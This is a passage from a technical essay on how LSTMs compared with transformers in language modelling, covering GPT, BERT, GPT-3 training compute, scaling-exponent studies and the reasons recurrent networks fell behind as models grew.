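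ELMo, the LSTM that most influenced the field in 2018, was a smaller version of the best 2016 model. Its dimensions were halved to reduce the computation needed to use it in other systems. The recurrent layers had 76 million parameters across both directions, and the part that processes characters had another 18 million. ELMo's perplexity was 39.7, much worse than the 30.0 that the full-sized model had reached two years earlier.

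OpenAI released GPT in June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues followed much the same plan as ULMFiT, but with a 12-layer transformer and a wider range of tasks. They trained the model on more than 7,000 unpublished books, which have long unbroken passages, and set new records on 9 of 12 tasks. OpenAI listed the computing required among the drawbacks, since pretraining had taken a month on eight GPUs.

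### GPT with an LSTM in place of the transformer

The GPT paper includes a direct test of the architecture. The team replaced the transformer with a single-layer LSTM of 2,048 units and kept the rest of the framework, including pretraining and fine-tuning. The average score over eight tasks fell by 5.6 points.

| Task | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 45.4 | 30.3 |
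| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 82.0 | 71.8 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 81.8 | 73.7 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 70.3 | 68.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE, a small dataset) | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 91.3 | 90.5 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 82.3 | 83.2 |
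| Average | 74.7 | 69.1 |

About a third of the drop in score comes from the grammar task. The two models scored nearly the same on sentiment, where a sparse version of OpenAI's byte-level LSTM had already scored 93.2, higher than GPT.

The comparison isn't a fair test of the two architectures, because the LSTM was probably much smaller. The paper gives no parameter count for it, but one layer of 2,048 units has about 23 to 34 million parameters, depending on the length of the word vectors. The transformer's 12 layers had about 85 million. The paper also mentions no separate tuning for the LSTM, and Melis and colleagues had shown how much tuning could matter. A deeper, tuned LSTM might have made up some of the 5.6 points, but we can't tell how many from this experiment.

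Pretraining made a much bigger difference than the choice of architecture. Training the transformer only on the labelled examples lowered its average score by 14.8 points to 59.9, far below the pretrained LSTM's score.

Two months later the ELMo team published *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), which compared LSTMs, a transformer and a convolutional network. The team pretrained each on the One Billion Word Benchmark and used it in the same way as ELMo. The LSTMs did best on all four tasks, usually by less than one point. The transformer had about half as many parameters in its main layers as the smaller LSTM (38 million against 76 million) and nearly the same perplexity (40.7 against 39.7). It also ran three to four times as fast, partly because the team had not fully optimised its LSTM code.

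The two experiments suggest that the architectures performed similarly at this scale, since the larger network performed better in each case. The training text may also have mattered. The One Billion Word Benchmark consists of separate sentences, so a model can't use context from earlier sentences, whereas GPT trained on passages of 512 tokens.

### From BERT to GPT-3

Google's BERT, in October 2018, made the transformer the default choice for pretraining. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid 15% of the tokens in a text and trained the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. GPT could use only the words to the left. These are the average scores they reported on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks:

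| System | Architecture | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo with a task-specific network | LSTM | 71.0 |
| GPT | Transformer | 75.1 |
| BERT-Base, 110 million parameters | Transformer | 79.6 |
| BERT-Large, 340 million parameters | Transformer | 82.1 |

Devlin and colleagues deliberately made BERT-Base the same size as GPT, and the two have almost the same architecture. The 4.5-point gap between them therefore comes from the new training task and about four times as much text. It is slightly larger than the 4.1-point gap between ELMo and GPT, which is itself partly due to the change from frozen to fine-tuned parameters. Anyone who looked only at the leaderboard in 2018 would have credited the transformer with much progress that had other causes.

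Transformers were also overtaking LSTMs at language modelling. A transformer beat the best single LSTM on the One Billion Word Benchmark in September 2018, and Transformer-XL, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, lowered the perplexity to 21.8 in January 2019. Transformer-XL processes a long text in segments and lets each segment attend to stored vectors from the previous segment, which brought back a form of recurrence.

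GPT-2 came a month later, with 1.5 billion parameters. It set records on seven of eight language-modelling benchmarks without training on any of them. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity was 42, presumably because the benchmark's shuffled sentences look unlike ordinary web pages. After GPT-2, the leading developers of large language models built transformers almost exclusively. Google's T5 reached 11 billion parameters in October 2019. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared how LSTMs and transformers improve with size, and OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May.

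At least one person anticipated the increase in size. *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* reviews a guess, made a month after GPT-2's release, that its successor would have between 100 billion and a trillion parameters.

Training compute followed a different pattern from the records:

| Date | Model | Architecture | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Jozefowicz, two-layer LSTM | LSTM | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
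| January 2017 | Shazeer, best model on the benchmark | LSTM with experts | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| April 2017 | OpenAI review model | LSTM | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| June 2018 | GPT | Transformer | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| October 2018 | BERT-Large | Transformer | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Transformer | at most 2 × 10²¹ |
| October 2019 | T5, largest version | Transformer | 3 × 10²² |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Transformer | 3 × 10²³ |

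These are rough estimates. The first two rows are calculated by multiplying the training times and processing speeds that Shazeer and colleagues give, extended to 100 passes through the data for the 2016 model. The review model and GPT figures assume 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and GPT's is a minimum because it is based on the number of words, which is lower than the number of tokens. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said GPT-2 was trained on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The GPT-2 estimate assumes that the chips ran at full speed. The BERT, T5 and GPT-3 figures are from the GPT-3 paper.

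The first GPT used about as much compute as Google's big LSTM had two years earlier, and less than the GNMT translation system, so a sudden increase in compute can't explain why GPT did well. Training compute then grew by a factor of about 5,000 in the 23 months between GPT and GPT-3, doubling roughly every two months. The dates alone don't show whether developers used more compute because transformers made better use of it, or because pretraining had turned out to be valuable and they would have scaled up whatever architecture they had.

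### Where LSTMs lasted

LSTMs lasted longest where data was scarce, input arrived as a stream, or a system had to act over a long period.

On Penn Treebank, Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 54.5 in January 2019, about the same as the best LSTM of similar size. In September, *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) improved on earlier LSTMs by three to four points and took the record on both Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. These models trained only on the benchmark's own text. With a million words to learn from, the main difficulty is overfitting, and researchers had spent years working out how to prevent it in LSTMs. LSTMs lost their advantage once models could train on outside text. GPT-2 had already reached 35.8 on Penn Treebank without training on it, and GPT-3 reached 20.5.

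Small labelled datasets were another reason ULMFiT stayed in use. *The merits of Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Small Datasets* (October 2019) describes Dutch versions of the model and applies them to book reviews. It compares them with traditional classifiers, so it gives little evidence of how ULMFiT would have done against BERT.

Merity, who had led the work on the AWD-LSTM, made a more pointed case for recurrence in November 2019. He trained his SHA-RNN, an LSTM with a single attention operation added, in about a day on one GPU. On enwik8, a benchmark of 100 million characters from Wikipedia, it scored about 1.07 bits per character (lower is better). The largest Transformer-XL scored 0.99, with several times as many parameters. The result was impressive for one person with one GPU, and Merity argued that the field might have developed differently if researchers had put the same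 effort into LSTMs. But SHA-RNN did use attention, and he didn't test it at a much larger size.

Speech recognition switched to transformers a year or two after text. In March 2019 Google put a recogniser built from LSTMs on its Pixel phones, where LSTMs are convenient because they update a fixed-size state as the sound comes in. By September researchers in Japan, the US and China had found that transformers beat recurrent networks on 13 of 15 speech benchmarks. Google's Conformer, which set a new record in May 2020, combined self-attention with convolution in its encoder but still had one LSTM layer in its decoder. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was a standard transformer throughout.

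Game-playing agents never had such a clear changeover. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, was built around a single LSTM layer of 4,096 units that held about 134 million of the system's 159 million parameters. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank at StarCraft II that October, used a transformer to process the units on the map and an LSTM to carry information over time. In 2022, DeepMind released Gato, a transformer trained on hundreds of games and other tasks. But DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft in 2023, still had a recurrent network at its core.

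In early 2019, OpenAI was willing and able to train a large LSTM, OpenAI Five, with far more compute than it was using for language. OpenAI put the training compute at about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 30 times the upper estimate for GPT-2 and a fifth of the figure for GPT-3. Most of that compute went into learning from games the system played against itself, so it doesn't show how well an LSTM language model would have done with the same amount.

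## Whether LSTMs gained less from scale: the experiments

To match a transformer, an LSTM might need a fixed multiple of the transformer's training compute at every scale, or its scaling exponent might be lower, so that the multiple grows with compute. The two cases can look alike in small experiments but differ greatly at GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the multiple were five at 10¹⁶ FLOP and doubled with every tenfold rise in compute, it would be about 900 at GPT-3's scale, instead of the five it would be if it were fixed.

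Two studies, one on speech and one on text, compared LSTMs with transformers by training compute, and both found a lower exponent for the LSTM. Two others measured how loss falls with more training data and found the same exponent for every architecture tested, but neither compared a pure LSTM with a transformer. The LSTM's lower exponent is probably real, though nobody has measured it well enough to say how far behind a transformer a very large LSTM would be.

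### More training data

The strongest early evidence for a fixed handicap came from Baidu. Six months after the transformer paper, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how fast error falls as the training set grows. For language modelling, they trained networks on 0.1% to 40% of the One Billion Word Benchmark and searched for the best model size for each amount of data. The loss was proportional to $D^{-0.0656}$, where $D$ is the amount of training text, so doubling the text lowered the loss by about 4.4%.

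Two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks all had this exponent, to within about 1%. The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer ones, but they improved at the same rate. In speech recognition, two systems with quite different designs also shared an exponent, 0.299. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture lowers the whole curve without making it steeper. They suggested that researchers could therefore test architectures on small datasets and expect similar relative gains on large ones.

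All their language models were recurrent, however, so the result shows only that recurrent networks scale alike. It also concerns data, and models with the same exponent for data can have different exponents for compute. The best size for a two-layer LSTM grew as $D^{0.69}$, and for a four-layer LSTM as $D^{0.78}$. If every model makes the same number of passes through its data, compute is proportional to size times data, so it grows as $D^{1.69}$ and $D^{1.78}$. The exponents for compute are then 0.0656/1.69 = 0.039 and 0.0656/1.78 = 0.037. That difference is tiny, but other models with equal data exponents could differ more.

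A later study of translation did include transformers. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained three kinds of model with about 300 million parameters each on up to 512 million sentence pairs. They fitted the loss with

$$L = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{D} + c\right)^{p}$$

where $D$ is the number of sentence pairs in millions, $p$ is the scaling exponent and $c$ reflects the limited capacity of a model of that size. A single exponent of 0.285 fitted all three:

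| Architecture | $\alpha$ | $c$ | Loss with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder and decoder | 1.969 | 0.057 | 0.87 |
| Decoder-only transformer | 1.817 | 0.110 | 0.97 |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 2.011 | 0.078 | 0.97 |

The last column is calculated as $\alpha c^p$. When data is scarce, $1/D$ is much larger than $c$, and the hybrid with the LSTM decoder needs $(2.011/1.969)^{1/0.285}$, or about 1.08, times as much data as the standard transformer to reach the same loss, which is a small, constant disadvantage. At this model size, the hybrid levels off at a higher loss than the standard transformer even with unlimited data. But the decoder-only transformer levels off at the same loss as the hybrid, so the LSTM isn't obviously the cause.

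This is weaker evidence about LSTMs than it first appears, because half of the hybrid is a transformer. The LSTM decoder can use the transformer's encoding of the whole source sentence, so it needs its own memory only for the words it has already produced. Bansal and colleagues also chose their training settings for a standard transformer and kept the hybrid's settings as close to those as possible.

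Random variation also limits the precision. Training on different samples of the data changed the loss by up to 2%, and Bansal and colleagues calculated that this is enough to give the fitted exponent a standard deviation of 0.02. They could therefore have missed a 10% difference between two architectures' exponents. They also warned that their finding might not hold for very different classes of architecture.

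### Model size and compute

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made a more direct comparison in January 2020. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not counting embeddings. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but were worse on later tokens.

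The gap depends on how much text comes before the word being predicted, so a fixed multiple can't fully describe it. But the result doesn't show that LSTMs had a lower exponent for compute either. Kaplan and colleagues report no fitted exponent for the LSTMs, and they compared the architectures by parameters, using models trained close to convergence. The most efficient use of a compute budget is usually to train a larger model and stop earlier.

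The result helps explain why earlier comparisons were mixed. LSTMs had been competitive in translation, where the text comes one sentence at a time, and on the One Billion Word Benchmark, where the sentences are shuffled. In both cases, nearly every token comes early in the relevant context.

The first published exponents for how the two architectures scale with training compute came from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), Droppo and Elibol of Amazon Alexa used 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. Their networks received 100 frames a second, each a description of the sound, and learned to reconstruct the latest frame and predict the next nine. The only part that differed was the module that gathers information from past sound, which was a stack of either LSTM or transformer layers.

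They trained networks of several sizes, recorded the loss as training went on, and drew a curve along the lowest loss that any network reached for a given amount of compute. Both curves had the form given in the first section, a power law plus a floor:

| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.306 | 0.306 |
| Scaling exponent | 0.167 | 0.197 |
| Reduction in loss above the floor from doubling compute | 10.9% | 12.7% |
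| Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor | 63.5x | 33.7x |

The LSTMs were better at small sizes, so the transformer could overtake them only through its steeper slope. With these exponents, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows as $C^{1-0.167/0.197}$, or $C^{0.15}$, which is a factor of 1.4 for every tenfold rise in compute. Droppo and Elibol don't report the constants of the two curves, so one can't calculate where the curves cross.

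Their LSTM was fairly strong. It had several layers, with layer normalisation and shortcut connections around all but the first, and they had looked for the best ratio of width to depth for each architecture separately. But they describe a single learning-rate schedule for all the models and give no margin of error for the exponents. The loss measures errors in predicted sound, and they didn't test whether a lower loss led to better speech recognition.

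### Small language models trained side by side

Gundlach and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on text. Their paper appeared in November 2025, and they revised it for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and again afterwards. They compared three kinds of language model:

- **The LSTM** has a single layer and mostly uses the settings that Melis and colleagues had recommended in 2017.
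- **The 2017-style transformer** uses an early method for encoding position, an early placement of layer normalisation, an older activation function and an older learning-rate schedule.
- **The modern transformer** replaces those four components with current ones.

All three trained on web text from C4, a public dataset, using GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and sequences of 128 tokens. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before reaching the best loss for its compute.

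The team subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards:

| | Exponent | Constant $A$ | Reduction in loss above the floor from doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 4.5% |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 6.0% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 6.2% |

The reductions in the last column are calculated from the exponents. The LSTM's exponent of 0.067 is close to the 0.0656 that Hestness and colleagues found, but this is a coincidence, because their exponent was for data and they subtracted no floor.

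The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4, so the extra compute it needed was not a fixed multiple. Even a loss of 4.4, which is a perplexity of about 81, is poor by modern standards.

The exponents of the two transformers are much closer to each other than to the LSTM's. At a loss of 5.3, the four modern components together gave only a 1.33-fold saving, and the team treats their effect as independent of scale. So the slope changed with the switch to the transformer, and about three years of later refinements to its components would have added little to that change.

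This agrees with one side of a theoretical dispute about what sets scaling exponents. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, and that changes to architecture or data affect only the constants. One mechanism is the softmax function, which slows progress in a particular way as predictions become more confident. Another is that a transformer's layers do similar work and average out each other's errors, so doubling the number of layers halves the error from limited depth.

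Their evidence comes from three families of transformers and no LSTMs. A one-layer LSTM has no stack of layers to average over, so it may well fall outside the group of models they describe. They allow that groups with other exponents exist. If they are right, minor changes to the transformer won't steepen its curve, but a very different architecture might.

Their theory also predicts a compute exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, for large, well-trained transformers, nearly twice the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues also cite other measurements: 0.092 to 0.106 from a study with the same tokenizer, and 0.154 from a DeepMind study with different data and a different tokenizer. These differences are at least as large as the one between the LSTM and the transformer, so only exponents from the same experiment are worth comparing.

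### How the gain grows with compute

The first section's formula for $G(C)$, which Gundlach and colleagues call $f(C)$, turns the fitted curves into a compute-equivalent gain at any budget. With $A_L$ and $a_L$ for the LSTM's constant and exponent, and $A_T$ and $a_T$ for the transformer's, the two losses above the floor are equal when

$$A_L\,C^{-a_L} = A_T\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-a_T}$$

Solving for $f$ gives

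$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A_L}{A_T}\right)^{1/a_T} C^{\,1-a_L/a_T}$$

For the modern transformer, the first factor is $(39.7/86.2)^{1/0.093}$, or about 0.00024. The exponent of $C$ is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the second factor is about 29,700, so the gain is 0.00024 × 29,700, or about 7. The same calculation at other budgets gives:

| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Gain, 2017-style transformer | Gain, modern transformer |
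|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7x | 7x |
| 10¹⁷ | 13x | 14x |
| 10¹⁸ | 22x | 26x |
| 10¹⁹ | 40x | 49x |
| 10²² | 220x | 340x |

Each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the modern transformer's gain by 1.9 and the 2017-style transformer's by 1.8. The published exponents have only three decimal places, and rounding alone can change these gains by a fifth or more. The fitted lines for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, a thousandth of the smallest compute in the fitted range. In principle the LSTM would be better below that point, as it was for small models in speech, but models that small have no practical interest.

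Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77x gain at 2017 levels of compute, which is more than the table suggests. This is probably because they start from the transformer's budget here, although their formal definition starts from the old method's. They assume that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year and reached 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023, which puts 2017 at about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. According to the fits, an LSTM would need about 87 times that compute to match a 2017-style transformer trained with it. Starting from an LSTM with that same budget gives a gain of only 29x.

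The team estimates that all the improvements it considered gave a combined gain of 3,360x by 2023, which is the product of three factors. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352x, if compute is divided between model size and data as Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020. A better division, which DeepMind published in 2022, contributes 3.7x, and improvements whose effect doesn't depend on scale contribute 2.6x. The switch to transformers therefore accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

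These figures are lower than those in the first version of the paper. The abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the ICML 2026 website still has a total of 6,930x, about twice the revised estimate.

### How much weight the fits can bear

The largest uncertainty comes from the narrow range of compute in the experiment. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The fit begins at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the LSTM's exponent is based on roughly one tenfold increase in compute. The estimate for 2023 extrapolates the fit over another five tenfold increases.

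Even the 29x gap seems to go somewhat beyond the data, since the fit implies that the LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4. At the loss where the fitted lines give a 7.9x gap, the team's individual training curves gave 5.9x. That would make the gap at small scale slightly smaller, but it does not show how fast the gap grows.

The reported margins of error, at most 0.001 for each exponent, reflect only how closely the points follow a line. Gundlach and colleagues regard the choice of training settings, the floor and the dataset as more important sources of error. They varied the assumed floor from 1.6 to 2.2, and the exponents changed little.

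They also tested what happens if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. When they changed only the exponent and kept the constant $A$ fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x. That range exaggerates the uncertainty. The constant is the curve's value at 1 FLOP, so changing only the exponent rotates the curve around a point 16 factors of ten below the data. The rotated curve then misses the losses they measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP by about 20%.

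A fairer test rotates the line around a point inside the experiment, the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total then ranges from 485x to 35,860x. This is still a 74-fold range, and it assumes that the exponent gap is accurate to within 25%. Every value in the range implies that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, but the range is too wide to show whether an LSTM version of GPT-3 would have been extremely expensive or infeasible.

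### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

A second problem is that the LSTMs grew mostly in their embeddings. The largest LSTM had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, which put 19.3 million parameters in the embedding (also used as the output layer) and only about 1.2 million in the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had a width of only 256, but its 16 layers had about 16 million parameters in total.

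| | Largest LSTM | Largest transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 384 | 256 |
| Layers | 1 | 16 |
| Parameters in the embedding | 19.3 million | 12.9 million |
| Parameters in the layers | 1.2 million | about 16 million |
| Share in the layers | 6% | about 56% |

These figures are calculated from the widths and totals that Gundlach and colleagues give. At every size, nearly all of the LSTM's arithmetic went into choosing among the 50,257 possible next tokens rather than processing the text. The smallest transformers had the same problem, but in larger ones a growing share of the compute went into the layers. The experiment therefore compares two ways of enlarging a model as well as two architectures, which may explain some of the difference in slope. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts because including them obscured the trend for transformers.

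Making the LSTM deeper did not help in Gundlach and colleagues' text experiment. Two layers did worse than one at every size and had a lower exponent, which supports their choice of baseline. But theirs was a plain LSTM, without the layer normalisation and shortcut connections that helped people train deep recurrent stacks in speech and translation. Droppo and Elibol used both and still found that the LSTM's exponent was 15% below the transformer's, compared with 28% in the text experiment.

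The short sequences probably helped the LSTM. In OpenAI's comparison, LSTMs fell behind on tokens late in a 1,024-token context, and 128-token sequences leave out most of that range. But the training setup put the LSTM at a disadvantage, because its error signal went back only 32 tokens at a time, whereas a transformer could learn from connections across all 128. Sending the signal back further would have used more memory but might have trained the LSTM to keep information for longer. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

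Tuning is a concern with LSTMs because in 2017 it reversed the ranking of several recurrent networks. Gundlach and colleagues used the same procedure to tune the learning rate for each architecture. They tried eight learning rates in short runs at each of 11 sizes, then fitted a formula for how the best rate changes with size. They took most of the LSTM's other settings from earlier work on small datasets.

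One of those settings was dropout, which Melis and colleagues had recommended. It switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent memorisation. Memorisation is unlikely with a large supply of web text, and removing dropout lowered a small LSTM's loss substantially, from 6.5 to 5.9. Other inherited settings might also be wrong for this amount of data. Better settings would steepen the LSTM's curve only if they helped large models more than small ones, which is possible because the best settings often change with size.

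The transformer's tuning can be checked against exponents that other researchers have reported, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how LSTMs scale. They say that thorough tuning at every size could improve the LSTM's result. Few people in the 2020s had a reason to spend much compute on a plain LSTM, and researchers who returned to recurrence mostly worked on new designs that are easier to train in parallel.

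### Estimates from published models

Two other teams estimated the gain from the switch without training any LSTMs. Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the published results of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They put the transformer's gain over the mostly recurrent models before it at 7.2x, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60x to Ho and colleagues' paper. That figure lies outside the interval, and it's unclear how Gundlach and colleagues arrived at it.

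The model that Ho and colleagues preferred gives all architectures the same exponents, so it can't show a gain that grows with compute. They also tried models that allowed the exponents to differ, and these predicted held-out results about equally well, accounting for 88% to 91% of the variation, compared with 91% for the preferred model. The published record is therefore compatible with either a fixed handicap for LSTMs or one that grows with compute. One reason may be that nearly all the largest models in the record are transformers, so there are few LSTMs to compare them with at high compute.

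Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated a gain of 20x to 50x from the training compute listed in the 2017 transformer paper. The lower figure is 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP divided by the base transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸, and the upper one is 1.2 × 10²¹ divided by the big transformer's 2.3 × 10¹⁹. But both numerators are for an ensemble of ConvS2S models, which are convolutional, so neither ratio compares a transformer with an LSTM. As the translation results showed, comparing single models gives a gain of 5x to 7x over the LSTM systems.

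Sanderson and colleagues also classed the transformer as an advance that helps mainly at high compute, and Gundlach and colleagues set out to test that idea. The evidence for it was the speech study by Droppo and Elibol and the argument that transformers make better use of parallel hardware. Better use of parallel hardware should shorten training time, but it doesn't explain why a transformer would need fewer operations.

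The translation results are also the best check on the fits at a larger scale, and they disagree with the fits. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the fits give the 2017-style transformer a gain of about 40x over the LSTM. Google's RNMT+ took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, or somewhat more, and it matched a transformer without using more arithmetic. The ELMo team's LSTM came similarly close on single sentences, with twice the transformer's parameters in its main layers.

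These results came from different tasks and much better LSTMs. RNMT+ had many layers, used attention to look back at the source sentence, and rarely had to remember anything for more than a few dozen words. The 40x figure applies at most to a plain LSTM predicting continuous text from its own memory. A developer in 2018 could have kept recurrence and added attention, and no one has measured the scaling exponent of that combination for language modelling at GPT-2's scale or larger.

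## Why LSTMs fell behind as models grew

Researchers usually give three reasons why LSTMs fell behind. Training processes each sequence one step at a time, which leaves parallel chips partly idle. All the information the network keeps from earlier steps has to fit into a state of fixed size. And the error signal has to travel back through every step, which makes connections between distant words hard to learn.

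LSTMs took longer to train because they left chips idle, but that does not explain why they also needed more arithmetic to reach a given loss. Their fixed-size state and the long path of the error signal could both have contributed, and there is some experimental evidence for each. Newer recurrent networks have reduced all three problems, idle chips included, but with trade-offs.

### Idle chips

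A GPU is fast because it does thousands of multiplications at once. An LSTM can't use all of that capacity because it processes only one token from each passage in the batch at a time.

Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, measured the cost in time. They compared an LSTM with a simplified version that can process all positions at once, using batches of 64 sequences on the same GPU:

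| | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, relative to 512 tokens | 1 | 8 | 8x |
| Time per training step, LSTM | about 700 ms | about 4,640 ms | 6.6x |
| Time per training step, simplified LSTM | 2.97 ms | 3.41 ms | 1.15x |

The LSTM times are calculated from the speedups that Feng and colleagues report, 235x and 1,361x. If the input and the state have the same length, the simplified network has 38% as many parameters as the LSTM, so it does roughly 38% of the arithmetic. The LSTM therefore does about 2.6 times as much arithmetic, but it took hundreds of times as long. Nearly all the extra time is overhead and waiting, which a FLOP count doesn't include.

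These speedups exaggerate the practical problem because the team wrote both networks in plain PyTorch and didn't use the library's optimised LSTM code. With better code, the slowdown is closer to twofold, as it was for the recurrent RNMT+ in translation.

Even good code can't remove the penalty entirely. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU splits each matrix multiplication among many small processors. In a recurrent network, each processor needs the others' results before the next step, so the results have to pass through slower memory. The GPU's matrix units also work on blocks of 16 rows. If memory allows only four sequences, the other 12 rows are padding, and 75% of the recurrent arithmetic is wasted. Larger models make this problem worse because they leave less memory for big batches.

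The usual FLOP estimates exclude waiting and padding, so idle chips can't explain the LSTM's lower scaling exponents. Idle chips could still have held LSTMs back in practice, because a team that waits twice as long for each result runs fewer experiments or trains smaller models.

### A memory of fixed size

A transformer layer with vectors of length $d$ stores a key and a value for every token, so after 1,000 tokens it holds $2{,}000d$ numbers. An LSTM layer holds only $2d$ numbers, in its cell state and hidden state, however long the text is. Widening the LSTM is an inefficient way to store more, because the number of recurrent weights grows with $d^2$.

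In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues tested how much of the preceding text an LSTM uses. They trained a well-tuned LSTM on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, then removed or scrambled parts of the preceding text at test time. Given only the last 150 tokens on Penn Treebank, or the last 250 on WikiText-2, the LSTM had a perplexity within about 1% of its value with the full text.

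The LSTM also kept less detail about older text. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back barely affected its predictions, but replacing those words with random ones did affect them, so the network seemed to retain the topic but not the word order. It also had trouble repeating specific words from that far back. For words that had appeared only in the distant text, deleting the earlier occurrences raised perplexity by just 2%, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12%.

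The lost detail would have helped the network predict words. Khandelwal and colleagues added a cache, which stores earlier hidden states and, much as attention does, gives more weight to words that appeared when the network was in a similar state. Without the cache, perplexity on words found only in the distant text was 28% higher on Penn Treebank and 53% higher on WikiText-2.

This fits the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that LSTMs fell behind on later tokens, but it doesn't prove that the size of the state was the cause. Khandelwal and colleagues also varied the size of the hidden state and the number of layers, and the LSTM still used about the same amount of context. If capacity had been the limit, an LSTM with a larger state should have used more. The models were trained on one or two million words, which may be too little to learn much about distant context, and the team didn't test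 a transformer on the same data.

Mishra and colleagues isolated the size of the state more directly. They trained four recurrent networks of about 410 million parameters, with and without a forget gate, and with either a vector or a matrix as the state:

| Forget gate | State | Numbers in state | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Vector | 1,360 | 33.45 | 302.34 |
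| Yes | Vector | 1,360 | 26.95 | 89.44 |
| No | Matrix | 86,016 | 26.41 | 48.03 |
| Yes | Matrix | 86,016 | 22.97 | 33.79 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when the final sentence alone isn't enough. The team concluded that the size of the state matters most. The LAMBADA results clearly support this, but on WikiText the forget gate alone helped almost as much as the matrix alone. LSTMs already have a forget gate, so the most relevant comparison for them is between the second and fourth rows. A state 63 times larger lowered WikiText perplexity by 4 points with almost no extra parameters.

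The same team compared a transformer with a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simplified LSTM from 2014 with two gates and a single vector as its state. M²RNN is the team's own network with a matrix state. The larger models are mixtures of experts with 7 billion parameters, of which they use about 1.1 billion for each token. Retrieval is the average score on six tests of finding information in a passage.

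| | WikiText perplexity, 410 million | WikiText perplexity, 7 billion | Retrieval, 410 million | Retrieval, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 25.80 | 14.80 | 15.3 | 25.2 |
| M²RNN | 22.92 | 13.80 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Transformer | 23.32 | 14.94 | 34.6 | 45.5 |
| M²RNN, with attention in one layer of eight | 21.53 | 13.00 | 46.9 | 55.6 |

At the larger size, the GRU matched the transformer on perplexity but was still 20 points behind on retrieval. A fixed-size state can seriously impair exact recall with little effect on average loss, probably because few words in ordinary text depend on a precise detail from far back. However, two sizes are too few to establish a scaling curve, and all the models used the same learning-rate schedule, which may not have suited the transformer.

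### Learning across many steps

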